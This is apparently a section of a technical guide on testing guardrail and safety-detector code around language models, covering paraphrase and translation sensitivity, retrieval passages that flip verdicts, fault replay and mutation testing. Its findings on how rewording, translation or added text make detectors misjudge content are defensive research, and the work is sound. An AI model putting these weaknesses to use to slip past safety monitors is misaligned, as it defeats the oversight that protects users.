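Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, looked at language models more broadly. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4, using tasks such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

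The researchers also had the correct answers to the source inputs, so they could check what the relations missed. In 27% of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in another 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. A detector that wrongly calls a text safe will often call its paraphrase safe too, so relations can't replace a benchmark with known answers. The relations also revealed problems in 11% of tests where the original answer was right, which checking only the original answer would have missed.

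### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Cho and colleagues reviewed 937 violations by hand (967 according to their methods section), and about 62% were real failures. Most of the false alarms came from the change to the input. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which could reasonably change a model's answer. Other false alarms came from comparing free text, where "son" and "successor" may both be correct. Detectors mostly avoid the free-text problem because their verdicts come from a short fixed list.

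Paraphrases are particularly risky when testing detectors, because a single word can determine whether a request is harmful. If a synonym tool turns "How should I shoot a wedding?" into "How should I open fire at a wedding?", the verdict should change.

Rerunning the tests does not remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran every failing test ten times in total. Among the violations they reviewed, 46% of those caused by a bad change to the input failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real failures. If the new text means something different, the model will consistently treat it differently.

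A filter can remove some bad paraphrases before the test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) uses a separate model to score whether the original implies the new version and whether the new version implies the original, then takes the lower score. The first direction catches added claims, and the second catches lost details. The filter also uses another score to reject text that has become much less natural. Human reviewers mostly agreed that the accepted versions kept their original label.

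How well such a filter works depends on its threshold. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" became "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the pair still scored 0.65 out of 1. For a guardrail, a person should read a sample of the accepted paraphrases and every violation that might lead to a product change. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so a team can drop the relations that raise the most false alarms.

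### How stable are current detectors?

Two studies of rewording seem to disagree. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot replies and gave them to two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. At least one paraphrase changed the label for 36–75% of the original replies that a detector had rated clearly unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had rated clearly safe.

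Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects in newer models. They reworded the user's request in six ways and left the agent's actions unchanged, so the verdict on each action should have stayed the same. After they subtracted the placebo rate, rewording changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model. They also translated the requests. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, before any subtraction:

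| Detector | Only spaces changed | Reworded by a person | Translated into Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 14.9% | not reported |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

TS-Guard and ShieldAgent are small models built specifically to judge agents. Most of ShieldAgent's changes are real responses to rewording, while almost all of GLM 5.2's are noise. Without the placebo column, GLM 5.2 would look nearly as sensitive to rewording as ShieldAgent.

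Better models probably explain part of the difference between the studies, but so does the way the studies count changes. Pinneri and Louizos count a reply as changed if any of its paraphrases changes the label. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of doing that, a reply with ten paraphrases would count as changed about 40% of the time. Pinneri and Louizos also reworded the text being judged, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the request before it.

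Averages can hide severe failures on individual requests. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed one English request for a hotel in Paris, and 92% of the same steps when the request was in Turkish. The 1,220 steps in the experiment came from only 58 requests, so the researchers warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. When the researchers removed the user's request, the model gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so it evidently judged these actions from the rest of the record. A relation can hold simply because the detector doesn't use the part of the input that changed.

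In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the surrounding code adds documents from a search to the user's question before sending it to the main model. She and colleagues tested how this affects detectors. They added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the judgements of Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B with and without the passages. On average, 10.9% of judgements of the questions changed, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, with 24% of its judgements changing. When the same detectors judged replies, 8.4% of judgements changed.

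These rates include noise, which may be considerable for the GPT-oss models. But noise alone would produce about as many corrections as new mistakes, so it can't explain the imbalance. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Telling the detectors to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes somewhat, but for most detectors, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong.

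A developer may be able to avoid the problem in code by sending the question and the documents to the detector separately. Tests with a marker classifier would not show the need for this, because the classifier finds its string however much text surrounds it.

### Do passing code tests give false reassurance?

Attackers write inputs that no developer expected, and a new model may phrase its replies in ways the detector handles badly. Tests with doubles still pass in both cases, so a team may think its guardrail is safe when it has tested only the easier half. In support of this objection, She et al. found that replies written by Gemma 7B caused the fewest changed judgements in Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most in GPT-oss-20B. A company that replaces its main model may therefore get a less reliable detector without changing any code.

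The objection is right that code tests provide no evidence about detection, but live tests are a poor substitute for them. A live test on the data above would miss a bug that removed the user's request before the call to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a test double that records its input would reveal it. Live tests can also make the main model's refusals look like the guardrail's. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a defence called ECSO passed every reply to a text-only request through unchanged, so any refusals of those requests came from the main model.

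It is better to divide the work between two kinds of test. Tests with doubles check that the right content reaches the detector and that every possible verdict leads to the right action, while live tests measure how good the verdicts are. When a live test fails, the team still has to find out which part was responsible. Terragni considers this one of the harder problems in testing software built on language models, but for guardrails, replaying a recorded verdict makes it much easier.

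The program has to record the request, the exact input to the detector, the detector's raw reply and the main model's answer. Suppose a live test finds that a harmful request got through:

```
function locate_fault(record):
    if record.detector_input lacks content that needs checking:
        return "code before the detector"

    if record.detector_reply is the wrong verdict:
        return "detector"

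    result = run(text = record.text,
                 attachments = record.attachments,
                 classify = always returns record.detector_reply,
                 model = sends record.answer)

    if result does not equal REFUSAL:
        return "code after the detector"
    return "something the record does not contain"
```

If the detector received only half of a document and answered "safe", the fault is in the code that prepared the input. If it received everything and answered "safe", the detector made a mistake. If it answered "Unsafe" with a capital letter and the replay lets the answer through, the code misread a correct verdict. A person may have to decide whether the verdict was wrong, but the replay needs no model calls. One run is enough because the code is deterministic. An empty reply contains no verdict, so the replay should test how the code handles it, and the team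 should also find out why the detector produced it.

The last line of the function covers cases where the replay refuses a request that the live system allowed. The live program may have used an old verdict from a cache, or a different version of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tying each test verdict to the versions and environment that produced it, and the same information would help explain the mismatch here.

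*Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) uses stored model outputs to trace wrong verdicts to their source. In its experiments, a model extracts facts from records, and fixed rules then use those facts to allow or deny a request. Of 21,000 test verdicts, 13 wrongly changed from deny to allow. The stored outputs showed that all 13 came from just three records, and that in each case the only wrong fact the rules had accepted was about an approval. Both sets of rules relied on that fact, so switching between them would not have helped.

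Replay is less conclusive when the model and the code interact. In the experiment with Wikipedia passages, the detector received the whole question and gave the wrong verdict, so the function above would attribute the error to the detector. But the easiest fix may be to change the code that combined the question with the passages. To check, the team can send the detector the question alone and the combined input, many times each, and compare the blocking rates. If the detector does clearly better on the question alone, changing how the code prepares the input may help more than replacing the detector.

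## How can one tell whether the tests are good enough?

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a test suite is thorough enough. "Every line has run" is one such rule, and the three tests of the small guardrail showed how little it guarantees. Stricter criteria can reveal other gaps, but each has a blind spot:

| Criterion | The suite is adequate when | A gap it can reveal | A gap it can't reveal |
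|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Every line has run | An error handler that no test runs | A result that no test checks |
| Branch coverage | Every decision has gone both ways | A block rule that no test triggers | A result that no test checks |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Tests show that each part of a decision can change the outcome by itself | A signal whose effect no test shows | A signal that the decision leaves out |
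| Mutation testing | Every planted fault makes a test fail | A test that runs the redaction but ignores its result | A check that nobody wrote |
| Specification coverage | Every required behaviour has a test | Attachments that skip the classifier | A requirement that nobody wrote down |

### Planting four faults

In mutation testing, a tool runs the test suite on many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one planted fault. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. All the tests must pass on the original program first, because a test that already fails would seem to kill every mutant.

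With the repairs from the earlier sections, the small guardrail looks like this:

```
function answer(request, classify, model):
    try:
        verdicts = classify(part) for each part of request
    on error:
        send REFUSAL
        return
    if any verdict does not equal "safe":
        send REFUSAL
        return
    reply = all chunks of model(request.text, request.attachments), joined
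    send remove_secrets(reply)
```

The parts of a request are its text and its attachments. The original three tests all pass on this version and still run every line. Here is how they do against four mutants:

| Mutant | Changed code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the redaction | `send reply` | Killed by "removes a secret" |
| Negate the block condition | `if every verdict equals "safe"` | Killed by "refuses an unsafe request" |
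| Turn an error into "safe" | `on error: verdicts = ["safe"]` | Survives |
| Send the classifier empty text | `classify("")` for each part | Survives |

The suite therefore has a mutation score of 50% at 100% line coverage. The error mutant survives because the test "handles a classifier error" accepts any string, including the main model's answer. The empty-text mutant survives because all three tests use stubs that ignore their input.

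Two tests from earlier sections kill both surviving mutants. The fault-injection test, which makes the classifier time out on a request containing the marker, kills the error mutant because the user receives "some answer". The test with the marker in an attachment kills the empty-text mutant because the fake classifier finds no marker in an empty string and returns "safe". Adding these two tests raises the score to 100%.

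### Mutants that change nothing

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Suppose a function finds the strictest of several decisions by replacing its current choice whenever it sees a stricter one. A mutant that also replaces the choice when the new decision is equally strict will always return the same result as the original.

Equivalent mutants make a test suite look worse than it is. If a suite kills 80 of 100 mutants and 10 of the others are equivalent, it scores 80% but has killed 89% of the mutants that any test could kill. Some researchers therefore leave equivalent mutants out of the total. No algorithm can identify them in every case, so a person or a language model has to judge the doubtful ones.

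*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that typically 10–15% of the mutants produced by rule-based tools are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that equivalent mutants bias the results, but cites industry reports that they are not the main obstacle to using mutation testing. Requiring a score of 100% is still a bad idea, because developers would waste time on mutants that no test can kill.

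### Faults worth planting in a guardrail

General-purpose tools make changes such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement. Research on access control suggests adding faults specific to the job. An access control policy is a set of rules about who may do what. *Automated Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2006) describes a separate component that reads these rules and permits or denies requests. Guardrail code does something similar with verdicts. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, also by Martin and Xie, sets out typical policy faults and a framework that plants them, detects equivalent mutants and determines which mutants the tests kill.

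The faults described in earlier sections suggest a comparable list for guardrails:

| Planted fault | A test that should kill it |
|---|---|
| Change "block" or "ask the user" to "allow" | A unit test of every combination of decisions |
| Accept any verdict that starts with "safe" | A property-based test with altered verdicts |
| Leave one part of the request out of the check | A test with the marker in that part |
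| Allow the request if the check fails | A fault-injection test |
| Delete the `return` after a refusal | A test that requires the refusal and nothing else |
| Skip the check on streamed replies | A comparison of streamed and complete replies |
| Delete a blocking rule | A request that only this rule blocks |
| Raise a harm threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 | A request with a score of 0.81 |
| Delete a log entry or write it twice | A test that counts the entries |

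The guardrail's design can affect whether a change makes a useful mutant. Swapping two rules introduces a real fault if the first matching rule decides, but it produces an equivalent mutant if the strictest decision applies.

A standard tool may leave out some of these faults on purpose. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's tool, which does not delete `return` statements because the result often fails to compile or runs forever. In the small guardrail, deleting the `return` after a refusal would send the user the refusal followed by the model's answer. A test that only checks whether the reply contains the refusal would still pass. Google's tool also skips logging statements because developers rarely want tests for them, but a guardrail's log may be the only record of why it allowed a request.

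Language models can write specialised mutants. Foster and colleagues describe a system at Meta that starts from a description of a concern, which in their case was earlier privacy faults. One AI agent plants a similar fault in the code, a second judges whether the resulting mutant is equivalent to the original code, and a third writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

The researchers ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's Android apps. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent to the original code, and wrote 571 new tests. Almost half of these tests, 277, ran no new lines, so a team that looked only at line coverage would have discarded them. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. A guardrail team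 could give such a system its own past incidents, though some of the tests would probably be unrelated to them.

Mutants are also a good way to judge property-based tests. In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) use handwritten mutants to compare ways of generating inputs. Each mutant is paired with a property that it breaks, which rules out equivalent mutants. Since the inputs are random, they run each test ten times by default and count a mutant as found only if every run finds it within a minute. A test that finds a fault in 63% of runs would find it in all ten only about 1% of the time, so a generator that seems adequate after one lucky run will usually fail this standard.

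### When several signals decide together

Suppose a guardrail blocks a request if the user is unverified, the harm score is above a limit, or the text matches a forbidden pattern. Three yes-or-no signals have eight combinations. MC/DC requires only four tests:

| User unverified | Score above limit | Pattern found | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Allow |
| Yes | No | No | Block |
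| No | Yes | No | Block |
| No | No | Yes | Block |

Each blocked request differs from the allowed one in a single signal, which shows that this signal can change the decision on its own. When signals are joined by "or", the criterion requires one more test than there are signals. Ten signals therefore need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

Ordinary condition coverage is much weaker. Two tests are enough to satisfy it, one with all three signals present and one with none, since together they make each signal both true and false and produce both outcomes. Both tests would still pass if a developer wrote "and" instead of "or", so that the guardrail blocked only requests with all three problems. The four tests in the table would catch this mistake.

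MC/DC can miss faults that appear only when two signals are present at once. A program that blocks only when exactly one signal is present passes all four tests but allows a request from an unverified user with a high harm score. With three signals, it is easier and safer to test all eight combinations in a loop. MC/DC becomes useful when there are too many combinations to test them all. A team can then also test random combinations and compare the results with those of a simple reference program.

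There is some evidence that developers neglect compound conditions when writing tests. In *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python*, Alimadadi and Gharachorlu (2026) studied 13 open-source projects whose tests cover more than 90% of their lines on average. One kind of mutant removed part of a condition, such as changing "if A and B" to "if A". They report that an average of about 18% of these mutants survived per project. Pooling the projects' figures gives 8 survivors out of 23, or about a third, though this is a small sample. In a guardrail, the removed part might be the check on unverified users.

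### Does killing mutants mean finding real faults?

A mutation score measures how well tests find planted faults, so its value depends on whether it predicts how well they find real ones. Papadakis and colleagues found only weak correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection when they compared suites of the same size. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites this result and calls the mutation score a contested proxy. The paper also compares suites of very different sizes, in one case 4 tests against 81, and warns that the result of that comparison applies only to the two suites, not to the styles of testing they represent.

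Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with tests written by language models, and found a stronger relationship when they compared one model with another. Models whose tests killed more mutants also tended to write tests that found more real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, or between about 0.70 and 0.83 when all the suites were fixed at 3, 5 or 10 tests. Within the tests of a single model, the correlation was weak.

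Zhao and colleagues suggest that the studies reached different conclusions about suite size because they built their suites differently. Earlier researchers drew a set number of tests from a pool covering a whole project, so larger suites covered more behaviour. Zhao and colleagues had a model write a suite for one method at a time, and a longer suite often meant only that the method needed more tests. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* found that suites with more tests and more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores. A large number of AI-written tests is therefore not evidence of thorough testing.

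The correlations come from tests written for correct code. Zhao and colleagues argue that mutation testing doesn't apply to faulty code, because it needs a suite that passes, and that would exclude the tests that expose the fault. For a guardrail, this means fixing the faults that the tests reveal before calculating a score.

More direct evidence comes from Google. Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed and planted mutants in the code from before and after each fix. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the old tests but was killed by the test developers added for the bug. If the tool had shown that mutant to the developer who introduced the bug, a test written to kill it might well have exposed the bug too. Line coverage would not have revealed the gap, because existing tests already ran the code. The tool would have prevented at most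 70% of the bugs, since developers can ignore a mutant or kill it with a test that misses the bug.

The researchers examined 50 of the remaining bugs by hand. In 27 cases, a better or additional kind of mutant might have helped. For the other 23, they couldn't think of a suitable kind, for instance because the fault was in a configuration or a higher-level specification. They conclude that mutation testing helps show whether developers implemented an algorithm correctly, but can't show whether they chose the right one.

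### How Google and Meta use mutants

Google's mutation testing tool shows surviving mutants to developers during code review, next to the lines they have just changed, and a reviewer can ask for a test that kills one. Google does not calculate a mutation score for its projects. When Petrović and colleagues studied the tool, it had generated 14.7 million mutants for about 660,000 code changes. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. The study was not randomised, but the researchers checked several other explanations, such as larger code changes, and none accounted for the result.

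Most possible mutants are not worth a developer's time, so Google's tool mutates only changed lines that tests already run, makes one mutant per line and shows at most seven per file. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), it had shown developers about 2 million of almost 17 million mutants. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a different approach, a Facebook tool that partly automates the search for useful kinds of mutants and where to apply them.

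Meta now also uses mutants to find bugs in code that developers have just written. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model works out what a code change is meant to do and how it might go wrong. The system plants those mistakes in the old code and writes tests that catch them. It then runs the tests on the new code, where a failure may indicate a real bug or just an intended change in behaviour.

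The study covered 22,126 generated tests, including some from simpler methods used for comparison. The researchers contacted engineers about 41 suspicious failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. About four in five reports were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one. That much extra work seems reasonable for a change to a guardrail's error handling.

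### The check that nobody wrote

If the small guardrail still had its attachment fault, a test suite could cover every condition and kill all four mutants without revealing it. The fault is a missing check, and coverage and mutation tools can only run or alter code that exists.

To find missing checks, the team has to compare the tests with a description of what the guardrail should do. The simplest version is a table of every route, kind of content and failure, with the required action for each. Part of one for the small guardrail might look like this:

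| Route | Content | Condition | Required action | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | Marker in the message | Everything works | Refuse | Yes |
| Complete reply | Marker in an attachment | Everything works | Refuse | Yes |
| Complete reply | Marker in an attachment | Classifier times out | Refuse | None |
| Streamed reply | Key split between chunks | Everything works | Redact | Yes |
| Streamed reply | Harmless question | Classifier times out | "Try again later" | None |
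| Streamed reply | Attachment over the size limit | Everything works | Not decided | None |

An empty cell in the last column means a test is missing. An entry of "Not decided" is more serious, because the program will do something with a very large attachment even if nobody has chosen what it should do. Two routes, five kinds of content and nine conditions make 90 rows, and a test can loop through them if test doubles replace the models.

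The table helps only if someone thinks to list attachments. A test can guard against omissions by reading every field name from the program's own definition of a request and failing if any is missing from the table. If a colleague adds a field for voice recordings, the test will fail until the team decides how to check them.

Another way to tell is to derive the requirements without looking at the code, as Weng and colleagues did for 496 call sites. Their agent considered five kinds of failure, which also make a good checklist for a guardrail: calling the model when the program shouldn't, straying from the task, malformed output, wrong content and harmful effects. The median call site satisfied only a third of its expected contract, although most had checks both before and after the call. Weng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether the checks are adequate instead of counting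 them, and using the contracts as test oracles.

Their repairs also provide indirect evidence about existing tests. For 19 of the faults they patched, they could run the project's own unit tests on the repaired code, and those tests all passed. Each unpatched version can be treated as a mutant of the repaired code. If the tests also passed before the patch, as a project's tests normally do, all 19 mutants survived.

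A complete table does not replace mutation testing, because a row can be marked "Yes" even when its test has a useless assertion, such as "handles a classifier error".

### What official guidance asks for

Aviation has rules about how thoroughly tests must exercise code, but guidance for AI applications mostly covers the model's behaviour. IMDA largely leaves the code around a guardrail model to ordinary software testing, though it recommends testing components even when the application's answers look right, because an application with faulty components can still give correct answers.

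Its advice on filters covers finding harmful content they miss and harmless content they block. For each missed item, it recommends getting the classifier's score and working out whether the classifier failed to recognise the content or the threshold was too high. A third possibility is that the score was above the threshold and the program failed to act on it. A tester who follows the advice would have the evidence for this but might not know to check for it.

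IMDA also suggests running an application with and without one of its components. For a guardrail, this is like testing one large mutant in which the whole filter has been deleted. If the results hardly change, either the main model was already refusing the harmful requests or the tests never exercised the filter.

IMDA recommends that a benchmark have at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, and more where the risk is higher. It estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. That seems too low. If failures are independent, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of triggering one, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. When a rare failure is in the surrounding code, a test double can produce it in a single test.

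### What it costs, and where to spend it

Mutation testing takes roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time the tests take to run. In the Python study, both the study's own tool, PyTation, and the established tool Cosmic Ray took about 25 seconds per mutant. PyTation needed about five and a half minutes for the median project and almost eight hours for the slowest. A guardrail's tests can be much faster if test doubles replace the models. If the suite runs in two seconds, 200 mutants take less than seven minutes.

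Tests that call a live model should not count toward the mutation score. They are slow and expensive, and a test that sometimes fails by chance will appear to kill mutants it cannot detect. If a suite contains 20 such tests and each fails independently 5% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of runs, so the suite would seem to kill most mutants even if it checked nothing.

Extreme scores can also indicate a faulty setup. Cosmic Ray's published score for marshmallow, a Python library with 1,129 tests and 97% line coverage, is 0% of 3,341 mutants. Its score for the web framework Flask is 100% of 4,034. PyTation's scores for the same projects are 78% and 77%. The two tools make different mutants, but that can hardly explain why marshmallow's tests caught none of Cosmic Ray's. A score of 0% can occur if the tests run an installed copy of the program instead of the mutated one, and 100%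 if they fail for an unrelated reason. A team can guard against both errors by also running the tests on the unchanged program, where every test must pass, and on a mutant that allows every request, where at least one must fail.

Few teams need to mutate their whole product. In the study by Weng and colleagues, all nine critical faults were in places where the program used a model's reply to choose its next step, turned it into data or executed it. In a guardrail, the equivalent code assembles the detector's input, reads the verdict, handles errors and carries out the decision. This code is often only a few hundred lines, so a team can examine every surviving mutant in it and rely on ordinary coverage reports for the rest of the product.
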